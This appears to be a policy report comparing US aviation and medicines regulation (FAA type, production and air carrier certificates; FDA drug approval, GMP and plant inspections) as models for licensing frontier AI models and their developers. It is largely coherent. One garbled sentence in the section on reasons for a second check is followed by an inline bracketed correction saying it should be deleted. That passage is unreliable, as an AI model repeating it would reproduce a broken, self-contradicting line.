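# Certifying both the product and its maker: aviation and medicines as models for regulating frontier AI

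## Licensing a product and licensing its maker

In aviation and medicines, governments check both the product and the organization that makes or operates it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft, their manufacturers and airlines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for drugs and the plants that make them. A *product approval* is official permission to sell or use a particular design, drug or AI model, based on evidence about that product. An *organization licence* is official permission for a firm or site to carry out an activity, based on its people, procedures, facilities and record. *Paired licensing* means requiring both, or a product approval plus an equivalent check of the organization.

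In 2026 several prominent people asked for AI rules modelled on those of the FDA or the FAA. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that new AI models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, as Bloomberg reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Five days later he said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the FAA as his model in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

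These people mostly have in mind a test before release. Amodei would also put some duties on the company, such as securing its models against theft and reporting incidents, but the government's power to block applies to the model. The FAA and the FDA also check the organization. Anyone who uses either agency as a pattern for AI regulation has to decide whether to copy these checks too, and the answer depends a good deal on how well they work for aircraft and drugs.

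### What a regulator can examine

A regulator can look at a new passenger jet's design, how copies are built, how an airline operates them, and the general fitness of the firm.

The FAA first approves the aircraft's design. According to the agency's *How it Works* (2026), the manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules the aircraft must meet, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each one. The manufacturer supplies engineering data and flies test aircraft, and FAA staff check the findings and inspect the prototypes. If they are satisfied, they issue a type certificate, which approves the design of the aircraft and all its component parts.

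A type certificate does not show that the manufacturer can build the aircraft properly more than once, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. FAA auditors visit the factory and examine its quality procedures, control of materials and oversight of suppliers to determine whether it can achieve *conformity*, meaning that each aircraft as built matches the approved design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA's *Certification* defines as signifying that the aircraft matches the design and is in a condition for safe operation.

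A well-built jet can still crash if the airline trains its pilots badly or skips maintenance. An airline therefore needs its own air operator certificate (called an air carrier certificate in the US). According to the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, inspectors first assess the design of the airline's operating systems, then watch them in use during proving tests with a real aircraft. The stated purpose is to keep out applicants who are "unwilling or unable" to follow the rules.

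A US airline also needs a separate authorization from the Department of Transportation, which assesses the company rather than any particular aircraft. The department's *U.S. Air Carriers* describes a three-part test: whether the managers have enough business and aviation experience, whether the company has the money to start or a verifiable plan to raise it, and whether its owners and managers have a history of safety violations or consumer fraud. The airline must continue to meet the test after it starts flying. It must file a progress report after its first year and notify the department promptly if its ownership or management changes substantially, if it expands greatly, or if it seeks bankruptcy protection.

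A tablet goes through a similar process, with some steps missing. The maker submits data to show that the drug is safe and effective, which corresponds to the review of the jet's design. Production must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules on how firms make, test and document medicines. Medicines have no close equivalent of the airline, since the "operators" are doctors, pharmacists and patients. The FDA also doesn't put drug companies through a general fitness test like the one for airlines. It does have a policy for firms whose data it no longer trusts, and its *Application Integrity Policy List* names companies for which it has deferred scientific review or begun to withdraw approvals.

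Product licenses and organization licenses overlap more than their definitions suggest. A production certificate approves a factory, but only for building a particular approved design. Approval under the US drug statute, Congress's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as since amended, belongs to the drug, but the government can withdraw it because the company kept bad records, refused inspectors access to them, or ran an inadequate plant.

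### Reasons for a second check

The simplest reason is that a test covers only a sample. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Suppose that 1 percent of the batch, or 20,000 tablets, is bad, and that the laboratory detects every bad tablet it tests. A random sample of 100 still has about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the 100th power) of containing no bad tablets. The share of bad tablets has to reach roughly 3 percent, or 60,000 tablets, before the sample has a 95 percent chance of including even one. Testing more would help, but the test destroys the tablet. The FDA concludes that quality has to come from the process, through maintained equipment, trained staff and reproducible steps. That is sensible, but the arithmetic shows only that sampling is weak. People have to measure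 whether inspecting the process works better.

An approval reflects what the regulator had seen by the day it signed, but the maker goes on making copies for years and can change a supplier, a machine or half its staff. A regulator with authority over the organization can also act on such changes before they show up in the product. A drug from a plant that breaks the GMP rules is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with it, and the FDA can ask a court to seize it without direct evidence of a defect. Yet the agency treats a breach as rather weak evidence about any one tablet, and usually advises patients to keep taking medicines from such a plant because the risk to them may be minimal and stopping may do more harm.

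The third reason seems to me-independent observers the most important for AI, and it concerns trust.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

Regulators also depend on evidence that the maker supplies, so even a careful review is worth little if the maker lies. *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) describes what the FDA learned after finding that some generic drug makers had given its staff illegal gratuities. Every firm that had given gratuities had also made fraudulent submissions. When investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, they usually found more in its others. These firms were already under suspicion, so the pattern does not show how common fraud was in the industry, but it does support the FDA's decision to examine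 the whole firm rather than just the one application.

Checking the organization does not remove this dependence. The general counsel of Boston-Maine Airways filed forged financial documents while the airline was seeking certification, and deceived the Department of Transportation for more than two years. The department repeated the false figures in two orders. It later revoked all the airline's operating certificates, reasoning that senior managers had either failed to follow the proceedings or known of the deception and kept quiet. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Boston-Maine Airways Corporation v. United States Department of Transportation* (2009). A flight test would not have exposed the forgery, but the fitness review had also relied on the airline's documents.

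### Reasons against

Checks take money and time. Daniel Lyons argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that mandatory vetting of AI models would add little security while harming innovation and competition. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points to the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, though such estimates leave out any harm the same caution prevented. Amodei, who wants stricter rules for AI, complains that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. These criticisms all concern product approval, so they don't show how much an organization licence would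 add to the burden.

The airline rules contain some duplication. FAA inspectors try to exclude applicants who are unwilling to comply with regulations, and Department of Transportation officials separately assess whether an applicant's key personnel are likely to comply. Two offices may learn more than one would, or they may only review the same evidence twice.

Each office may also relax because the other exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two checks would miss a certain fault 10 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, the fault gets past both 1 percent of the time. If both offices rely on the same false document, that figure could be as high as 10 percent, in which case the second check adds nothing. If each office counts on the other and grows careless enough to miss the fault 35 percent of the time, even independent checks let it through about 12 percent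 of the time, which is worse than one careful check. The value of a second check therefore depends on how separate it is from the first, and many faults are within reach of only one check anyway.

### Frontier models and their developers

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model as newer models improve on it.

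Developers train a model by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the training material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a frontier training run as expensive, long and preceded by much planning, which would give a regulator a chance to act before it starts. The developer tests the model for abilities and dangers, and its staff may use it inside the company. To release the model, the developer can offer it as a service while keeping the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to copy. After release, the developer may train the model further or give it new tools.

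A test before release checks a model at only one point. The model could cause harm earlier, through stolen weights or internal use, and a later update could change what the regulator tested. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk to include a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Most of those activities happen inside the company, which is the main reason to consider checking the developer as well.

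### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Legal texts show what regulators are allowed to demand, but not whether they demand it in practice. Accident and fraud investigators can often reconstruct how a particular fault got past everyone, but because they start from failures, they cannot say how often the same checks succeed.

Statisticians can supply defect rates, but they risk confusing the effects of inspection with the reasons plants were chosen for it. The FDA uses reports of defective drugs to pick some of the plants it inspects, so a researcher who compared inspected plants with the rest might find more defects at the inspected ones and conclude that inspection does harm. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that inspection helps. If inspectors visit plants after an unusually bad year, many of those plants will improve the next year whether or not anyone visits, and the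 researcher could attribute the improvement to inspection.

Laboratory tests of medicines on sale measure the tablets themselves, which is closer to what patients care about, but a bad result does not by itself show which check failed. Agreements between regulators show whose inspections officials are prepared to rely on. This is some evidence of quality, but the agreements also reflect diplomacy and the wish to save money. Trials of certification for software makers are more similar to AI in subject, but a small trial may still be weak evidence of what a compulsory regime would do.

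The comparison of AI with aircraft and drugs is an analogy, so it does not explain why AI systems fail or show how often they do. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) name several ways the comparison with drugs fits badly: the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, the risks may spread from one place to another, and several actors may share the work of building and deploying a model. They still expect that better testing and experiments with regulation could overcome some of these difficulties. Until regulators try auditing AI developers, a good record of factory audits in aviation is a reason to test such audits, but it does not show how often they would catch a fault.

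## What aviation law requires of the design, the factory and the airline

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines a factory or an airline as an organization. But anyone may submit an airliner design for approval, and the FAA then judges only the design.

At every stage the company does most of the checking itself. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) quotes a 1984 Supreme Court opinion under which manufacturers and operators have the duty to make aircraft conform to the safety rules, and the FAA is responsible for "policing compliance". The Court accepted that the agency would work through spot checks and decide how many to make given its staff and budget. The Court also barred people from suing the government over those decisions.

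### The design

A manufacturer planning a new twin-engine airliner would follow the procedure in part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. Under section 21.13, "any interested person" may apply for a type certificate. The manufacturer submits a form, a three-view drawing and some preliminary data. It does not have to show that it employs good engineers or has a reliable way of checking their work.

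A design must meet a set of rules called the *certification basis*. Under section 21.17, these are largely the rules in force on the date of the application, which for an airliner lasts five years. A manufacturer that takes longer can file a new application under the current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it must meet the rules in force on some date no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate, so it cannot keep using old standards indefinitely. If the airliner has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" under section 21.16 to hold it to the same level of safety as those rules provide.

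Many of the standards set a result and leave the method to the designer. The National Research Council describes one of the main goals as a chance of no more than one in a billion that a safety-critical system will fail in an hour of flight. Flying the aircraft can't confirm this, because a fleet would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below one in a billion. Section 21.35 requires at least 300 hours of reliability flights if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The manufacturer has to supply the rest of the evidence through analysis and tests of individual parts, and the FAA has to decide how far to trust that evidence.

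A *means of compliance* is the way a manufacturer shows that its design meets a requirement, such as calculating the load on a wing or breaking a test wing in a laboratory. Section 21.20 of the eCFR also requires the manufacturer to sign a statement that it has complied with every requirement. The manufacturer must inspect and test the aircraft before the FAA does, and may not alter it in between without permission, so that both examine the same aircraft. The manufacturer's own pilots fly first and report their results. It must stop the flight tests if its pilot is unwilling to fly one, or if it finds a fault that would make further testing unduly dangerous.

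Under section 21.21, the FAA must then find that the aircraft meets the requirements, or that other factors compensate for any it misses, and that no feature makes it unsafe. If the FAA makes these findings, the applicant has a right to the certificate. The company's character has little bearing on the decision, with exceptions such as the separate provision listed in the U.S. Code (2011) for denying certificates over counterfeit parts.

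The type design that the FAA approves includes drawings, the materials and manufacturing processes that determine the structure's strength, and mandatory limits on maintenance. A factory that changes how it bonds two panels may therefore depart from the approved design even if the finished part looks identical.

### The factory

Section 21.132 of the eCFR limits production certificates to those who hold the type certificate, a license to use it, or a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design.

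The manufacturer must give the FAA a description of its organization, including who is responsible for quality and how those people relate to management. It must also name an accountable manager with authority over all production, and document a quality system with the fifteen elements in section 21.137, to the extent that they apply. When a supplier delivers a fuselage panel, for example, the manufacturer needs procedures to ensure that everyone is working from the current approved drawings, that the panel matches them, and that the measuring instruments are accurate. If the panel fails inspection, staff must keep it apart from the good ones, only authorized people may decide what happens to it, and anyone who discards it must make it unusable. If a bad panel leaves the factory anyway, the manufacturer must find out why and correct the cause. It must also audit its own system and keep quality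 records for at least five years, or ten for critical components.

FAA staff audit all this before the agency issues the certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, they tell the applicant in writing what to correct and audit again if necessary. They can come back at any time, and under section 21.140 they can also inspect suppliers' plants. The manufacturer needs approval before it moves a factory, and must notify the FAA immediately of any change to the quality system that may affect whether its aircraft match the design. The certificate comes with a *production limitation record*, which lists every model the holder may build, and the holder must apply for an amendment to add another.

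A manufacturer can start building with only a type certificate, but normally for no more than six months after receiving it. During that time it must present every aircraft to the FAA for inspection, along with a statement that the aircraft matches the design. The FAA warns that this takes more of its staff's time and that its limited resources may cause delays, so manufacturers have a reason to get their production certificates quickly.

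Under section 21.183, once a manufacturer has a production certificate, each new aircraft is entitled to its airworthiness certificate "without further showing". The FAA may still inspect the aircraft but doesn't have to, and the manufacturer must still test-fly each one before delivery. Here, the check on the organization partly replaces the check on the product. This saves a great deal of inspection if the factory's quality system is good, but it also removes a routine inspection that might have exposed a bad one.

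The rules on transferring certificates also separate the product from the organization. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a company can sell or license a type certificate after notifying the FAA, and an airworthiness certificate passes to the new owner along with the aircraft. But no company can transfer a production certificate, so a company that buys the design of an airliner still has to show that its own factory can build it.

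For replacement parts, the FAA combines the design and production approvals in a single document, according to its *Production Approvals*. It still checks both the design and the manufacturer's ability to produce it.

### The airline

An airworthiness certificate stays valid only as long as somebody maintains the aircraft properly, and for an airliner that is the airline's job. Part 119 of title 14 contains the FAA's rules for certifying airlines, and part 121 contains the operating rules for airlines with large aircraft. An airline must apply for certification at least 90 days before it intends to start flying.

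Section 119.65 requires an airline to fill five posts with qualified, full-time people: a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector. The FAA can approve a different set of posts for a particular operation. Section 119.67 sets the minimum experience for four of the five posts. At an airline with large aircraft, for instance, the director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, have at least three years of recent management experience and have served as a pilot in command. The FAA can waive some of these requirements for people with comparable experience. The airline must name these managers and state their duties and authority in the manual required by section 121.133, and it must tell the FAA within ten days if any of them leaves.

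Under sections 119.33 and 121.163, the FAA requires the airline to conduct proving tests while following the operating and maintenance rules that would apply if it already held a certificate.

If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the certificate together with *operations specifications*, which set out what the airline may do. Under section 119.49, these cover the types of service, routes, airports and intervals between overhauls. They also list each authorized aircraft by registration and serial number, and the airline may not fly one that isn't on the list. An airline that takes over an airworthy jet from another airline must therefore add it to its own specifications before flying it. It must apply at least 90 days ahead if that type of aircraft is new to airline service.

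Under section 119.39, the FAA may also refuse a certificate if the applicant has previously had one revoked, or if a proposed key manager or substantial owner materially contributed to another airline's losing its certificate. Without this rule, the people behind a failed airline could start again under a new name. To protect inspectors' independence, another provision bars an airline from using a former FAA inspector to represent it before the agency if that person inspected the airline within the previous two years.

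### The airline's fitness

The FAA cannot issue an air carrier certificate until the airline has economic authority from the Department of Transportation. To grant that authority, the department must find the company "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and obey the law. The eCFR's *Data to Support Fitness Determinations* (14 CFR part 204) shows how much evidence the department considers in its three-part test of management, finances and compliance record.

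The airline must describe the experience and responsibilities of its management, including its directors, vice presidents and chief pilot, and of consultants who advise its managers. It must submit three years of accounts, if it has been in business that long, and forecasts for its first year of normal operation. The US Department of Transportation also requires an outside party to verify that the airline has the capital it needs. The airline must disclose pending enforcement actions, recent accidents, and any charges of fraud, felony, antitrust violations or deceptive practices in the past ten years against the company, its major owners or its key personnel. A senior officer, principal owner or company lawyer must certify that the application contains no knowing falsehoods, and can face prison if it does. The general counsel of Boston-Maine Airways nevertheless forged the airline's financial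 documents.

Part 204 of the eCFR also specifies which changes are substantial enough to require new fitness data. They include a new chief executive, a shareholder reaching 10 percent of the voting stock, the replacement of half the other key personnel within a year, and a move from cargo to passengers. An airline that doesn't fly for a year loses its authority. The department can also restrict a new airline at first, for example by limiting its number of aircraft and making it prove its fitness again before it expands.

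The department and the FAA both review the history of violations, but otherwise they mostly check different things about managers. A company whose chief pilot has an excellent flying record could be about to run out of money, and a rich company with honest owners could hire a director of maintenance who has never run a maintenance shop.

### Changes, failures and sanctions

Manufacturers keep altering aircraft after the FAA has approved them, and Part 21 of the eCFR sets approval rules according to the size of the change. A *minor* change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA can let the manufacturer approve minor changes by an agreed method before submitting any data. Any other change is *major*, and the manufacturer must submit data and show that the changed design complies. If a change is so extensive that the FAA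 would have to reinvestigate nearly the whole aircraft, section 21.19 requires a new type certificate.

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft design, section 21.101 requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the rules in force on the date of the application. Exceptions allow earlier rules for areas the change doesn't affect, for changes the FAA finds are not significant, and where meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. A new version of an old airliner can therefore legally keep features that would not be allowed in a completely new design. Boeing introduced the 737 MAX as a changed version of the 737. The FAA must treat a change as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. This test is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that an assumption has failed, and the manufacturer usually knows most about what it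 assumed.

Holders of type certificates must also report failures. Section 21.3 of the eCFR lists thirteen kinds of event, among them engine failures, fires caused by a defective system, and cracks in the main structure. Holders must also report a defect that their quality system missed if they determine that it could cause one of these events. The 24-hour deadline, which is extended over weekends and holidays, runs from when the company determines that a reportable failure occurred, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion gets more time.

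If the problem is a design fault, the FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, an order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. The manufacturer must then propose a design change if the FAA asks for one, and give the details to every operator once the FAA has approved it. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that the FAA's aircraft certification service made continued airworthiness its first priority, ahead of certifying new products.

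Type, production and air carrier certificates have no fixed expiry date and last until the holder surrenders them or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise ends them. The U.S. Code allows the FAA to reinspect an aircraft or the holder of a production certificate at any time, and part 119 allows inspectors to visit an airline at any time or place. An airline that withholds its records can lose its certificate for that alone.

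Separate certificates also let the FAA choose what to act against. It can suspend one airline's certificate without grounding the same type of aircraft at other airlines. If a factory loses control of quality, the FAA can suspend its production certificate while aircraft that the factory built correctly continue to fly. If the FAA could approve only the product, it would have to act against the design even when the design was fine. The FAA can also narrow an airline's permissions by amending its operations specifications. It normally gives the airline at least seven days to comment and another 30 before the amendment takes effect, but in an emergency it can act the same day.

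### Delegation

The FAA delegates some of these findings to people outside its own staff. Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code allows it to delegate to a "qualified private person" the examinations, tests and inspections that lead to a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Program* explains that this "person" can be an organization. A unit of a manufacturer's own employees can therefore make official findings for the FAA about the manufacturer's aircraft.

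Delegation was already widespread when the present system began. *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had delegated the "vast majority" of its safety certification work to about 13,600 outside people and organizations in 18 programs. The FAA created the current system for organizations with its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). Congress later added a separate section on these authorizations to the U.S. Code.

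Delegation lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft far better than its own staff is likely to. It also makes the design approval depend on the organization, since a finding by a company's own unit is worth little if managers can pressure the people who make it. The FAA therefore has to supervise the unit as well as the design. Auditors have found weaknesses in this supervision, and GAO concluded that the agency needed to strengthen its management of its delegation programs.

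An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee these company units. The agency's staffing model left out basic facts such as a company's size and type of work.

### Approving the design organization

The European Union regulates the designer more directly. Under its Regulation 748/2012, a company that wants a type certificate for an airliner must hold a *design organisation approval* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). To get one, the company must show that it has competent staff and a system for controlling its design work, including an independent check of its evidence of compliance. The approval lets the company do some things without going back to EASA, such as approve minor design changes. European factories need a *production organisation approval*, which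 is broadly similar to the American production certificate.

An approved European design organization uses its own powers, whereas an American company's delegated unit acts for the FAA. The European company must also pass the organizational check to get its type certificate, while an American company can apply without a delegated unit.

The United States planned to adopt something similar. The National Research Council's 1998 report contains a draft law under which the FAA could license design organizations to certify that their own designs met the standards. Manufacturers wanted the licence largely because it would relieve them of some product review. While a bill was before Congress, a representative of their trade association told AVweb (*New Certifications Rules Help Manufacturers*) that the bill would bring US rules into line with Europe's and give companies more control over certification.

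The law, which Congress passed in 2003, required a system for certifying design organizations and allowed the FAA to rely on their statements of compliance when issuing type certificates, according to an FAA order. In *Certified Design Organization (CDO) Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2006), the FAA chartered a committee to work on the rules. In 2012 Congress extended the plan to production organizations, according to the U.S. Code, and the FAA (2012) chartered another committee to consider treating design companies more like it already treated factories.

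Design organization certificates still exist only in the statute. In February 2026 the relevant section of the U.S. Code was still headed *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, but as of June 2026 the FAA's part 21 regulations contained no procedure for getting a design organization certificate. More than twenty years after Congress acted, any interested person can still apply for a type certificate.

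### Safety management systems

The FAA has since moved part of the way by requiring some manufacturers to have a *safety management system*, a formal, company-wide procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. It had already required airlines to have one in a 2015 rule. In 2020 Congress told it to extend the requirement to companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate, and it did so in *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which also drew on an international review of the 737 MAX. EASA already required design and manufacturing organizations to have such a system.

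The details are in part 5 of title 14, the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*. The manufacturer must name an accountable executive who is responsible for safety and controls the necessary money and staff. Employees must be able to report hazards confidentially and without fear of reprisal, and a company with both certificates must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. If the company finds a hazard, it must tell any supplier or airline that could help to fix it.

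Existing manufacturers had to submit their plans by November 28, 2024, and have until May 28, 2027, to get the systems running, so it is too early to judge the effect. The FAA expects the rule to improve safety because these companies are closest to the hazards and know most about their products. Their knowledge is a good reason to give them the job, but it also makes it hard for an outside inspector to judge how well they do it.

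The rule exempts companies that hold only approvals for modifications or parts, though they can join a voluntary program, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024). Part 5 also exempts a new company that has applied only for a type certificate, until it applies to produce the aircraft or licenses the design to another manufacturer. By then it may have made most of its important design decisions.

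## What medicines law requires of the drug and the plant

An American drug company gets a single approval that covers both the drug and the plants that will make it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer gets separate certificates for its design and its factory. Federal law provides no general licence to manufacture medicines. The FDA checks a plant when a company names it in a drug application. After approval, the agency keeps inspecting the plant and can act on violations of the manufacturing rules.

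### From the first trial to the application

Suppose a company has developed a tablet for high blood pressure. Before testing it on people, the company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, a trial plan and information on how it makes the tablet. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these, unless the agency stops it with a *clinical hold*. The first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly measures side effects and how the body handles the drug. The company then tests whether the drug works, first in up to several hundred patients and then in several hundred to several thousand.

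The company can ask the FDA to agree in advance on the design and size of its main trials. The U.S. Code (2020) requires the agency to put any such agreement in writing. Once testing has begun, the agreement can change only if the company consents, or if the director of the reviewing division finds a new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. This gives the company some protection against spending years on a trial and then learning that the FDA wanted a different one.

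The application must contain full reports of the trials, a list of ingredients, the proposed labelling, and a full description of the methods, facilities and controls used in manufacturing. The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide, or longer if the company agrees. In practice the agency takes 60 days to accept an application for review, and aims to finish a standard review of a new active ingredient within ten months after that.

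The eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* lists the grounds for refusing a new drug application (NDA). The FDA may refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, fail to show that it is safe, or leave too little information to tell. It may also refuse if the company lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled trials. The FDA can therefore refuse a drug without proving that it is dangerous, because the company has to show that it is safe and effective. The FDA may also refuse an application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

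### Refusing a drug because of its plant

The FDA may also refuse the tablet because of where and how the company plans to make it, even if the drug succeeded in every trial. It can refuse if the methods, facilities or controls don't comply with good manufacturing practice, or are inadequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity, stability and *bioavailability*, which is roughly how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. It can also refuse if a plant that should be registered isn't, or if the company won't let inspectors see the facilities and records.

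The FDA evaluates each manufacturing site named in the application. A company may buy the active ingredient from one plant and pay another to press the tablets, so its approval can depend on firms it doesn't own. The company may also run its trials on tablets from a pilot plant and build a full-sized plant later, unless the FDA decides it needs to see full-scale production first.

These refusals are common. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* analyzes nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that required the agency to assess a plant. By May 2026 the agency had answered 28 percent of them with a *complete response letter*, which tells the company what stands in the way of approval. Problems at a plant accounted for 43 percent of those letters, or 12 percent of all the submissions. In more than half of these cases, the plant already had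 a bad inspection result, final or provisional, when the company applied. The FDA points out that companies could have avoided many of the letters by naming only plants in good standing, though that is easier for a company with several plants to choose from.

Congress also decided what happens when drug reviewers and plant inspectors disagree, or when inspectors hold up a review. Under the U.S. Code, the reviewing division's written decisions bind the field and compliance staff unless those staff can show the division why it should change them. The division may not delay its work to wait for information from the field unless it determines that the delay is necessary to ensure a safe and effective drug. A late or missing inspection therefore doesn't automatically block approval.

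### Good manufacturing practice

The main GMP rules are in parts 210 and 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 211 covers finished medicines. Makers of active ingredients must also follow GMP, but under the statute and FDA guidance rather than part 211.

At the tablet plant, a *quality control unit* must have the authority to approve or reject every ingredient, package and finished batch. Staff must hold each delivery of ingredients until they have sampled and tested it. They must follow written procedures and keep a record of each batch that shows the equipment used, who carried out each significant step and who checked it. The laboratory must confirm the identity and strength of the active ingredient before the unit releases the batch, and must test how the tablets age to justify the expiry date. If a batch fails or its records contain an unexplained discrepancy, the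 company must investigate that batch and any others that may have the same problem, including those it has already shipped.

Part 211 often leaves the method to the company. It requires equipment of "appropriate design" and "adequate size" without defining either for a tablet press. The statute also refers to *current* good manufacturing practice, so a plant that was acceptable twenty years ago may fall short today even if it hasn't changed. This lets the standard rise without new legislation, but it leaves inspectors and companies more room to disagree about what the standard is.

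A drug made in violation of the rules on manufacturing practice is legally "adulterated", even if every tablet passes its tests. The U.S. Code's *Drugs and Devices* (2010) uses the same term for a drug that contains filth. Congress added the manufacturing-practice provision in 1962.

The strict definition is useful because laboratory tests check only for faults that someone anticipated. Contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, passed the standard tests of its day and reached patients in 2007 and 2008. The definition also lets the government go to court over a badly run plant without waiting for someone to find defective tablets.

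### Inspections and their outcomes

The FDA inspects plants for three main reasons. A *pre-approval inspection* helps it decide on a pending application. Inspectors check whether the plant is ready to make the drug, whether its processes match those in the application, and whether the data are genuine. According to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, routine *surveillance inspections* monitor manufacturing practices, and *for-cause inspections* follow a complaint or another reason to suspect quality problems.

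The FDA doesn't visit every plant in every application. It treats a plant as higher risk if nobody has inspected it before, if it hasn't shown it can do the kind of work involved, or if it has a history of serious violations. For other plants, the agency may rely on its own earlier inspections, a foreign regulator's inspection, or records it orders the plant to send. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the FDA made 156 visits to support decisions on applications. It relied more often on substitutes, using 141 reviews of requested records and 69 inspections by foreign regulators.

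At the end of a visit, inspectors give the company a list, called Form 483, of any violations they think they have seen. The FDA later puts the inspection into one of three classes. *No action indicated* means inspectors found nothing objectionable. *Voluntary action indicated* means they found problems, but the agency does not plan to take or recommend official action. *Official action indicated* (OAI) means the agency plans to take or recommend official action. The company can respond before the agency decides on a class, and an inspection that first looks like OAI may end up in a milder class.

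In fiscal year 2025 the FDA carried out 1,248 surveillance and for-cause inspections of drug plants, 702 in the United States and 546 abroad. That was up from 972 the year before, with almost all the increase in the United States. When 61 inspections by foreign regulators are included, 22 percent ended with no action indicated, 60 percent with voluntary action indicated and 18 percent with official action indicated. The FDA looks harder at plants it considers risky, so these percentages can't be applied to all drug plants.

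American plants had significantly more OAI results than the global average, at 21.6 percent, and Chinese plants significantly fewer, at 8.0 percent. This doesn't show that Chinese plants are better run, because there were differences in which plants the FDA chose, and many foreign plants knew that inspectors were coming, while the agency normally visits American ones without notice. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by the FDA officials Miller and Zeta, reports that only 19 percent of the China office's inspections were unannounced in fiscal year 2025. The share had risen to 61 percent in fiscal year 2026 at the time of writing, and in India it rose from 47 to 87 percent. If inspectors have been missing problems because their visits were announced, the results in both countries should now get worse.

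### How the FDA chooses plants

Until 2012 the law required the FDA to inspect American drug plants every two years but set no schedule for foreign ones. Congress replaced this with a schedule based on risk. The FDA must consider how dangerous a plant's products would be if something went wrong, the plant's history of recalls, and when and how often inspectors have visited. A plant that makes sterile injections should therefore be inspected sooner than one that makes skin cream, if their records are similar. The agency scores plants with a statistical model, and for fiscal year 2026 it added data on how much of each drug companies make. Miller and Zeta write that a plant with stable operations and a record of complying voluntarily may get a lower priority.

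To use such a schedule, the FDA has to know which plants exist. Plants that make drugs for the American market must register and list their products, but registration doesn't signify approval. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA had 5,953 sites in its catalogue of human drug manufacturers, and its 1,248 inspections come to about one for every five.

Of these sites, 46 percent make only products that companies may legally sell, or in practice do sell, without an approved application, such as medical gases, many over-the-counter medicines and homeopathic products. Without an application there is no pre-approval inspection, so the FDA may first see such a plant after its products are already on sale. This could not happen if every plant needed a licence before it opened.

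### Sanctions

After an OAI result, the FDA often sends the company a *warning letter*, in which it describes the violations and asks how the company will correct them. It also publishes the letter on its website. The letter carries no fine, but it can be expensive because the FDA may hold up every pending application that lists the plant. The FDA sent drug plants 105 warning letters for quality problems in fiscal year 2024, the most in five years (Eglovitch, *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic*, 2025).

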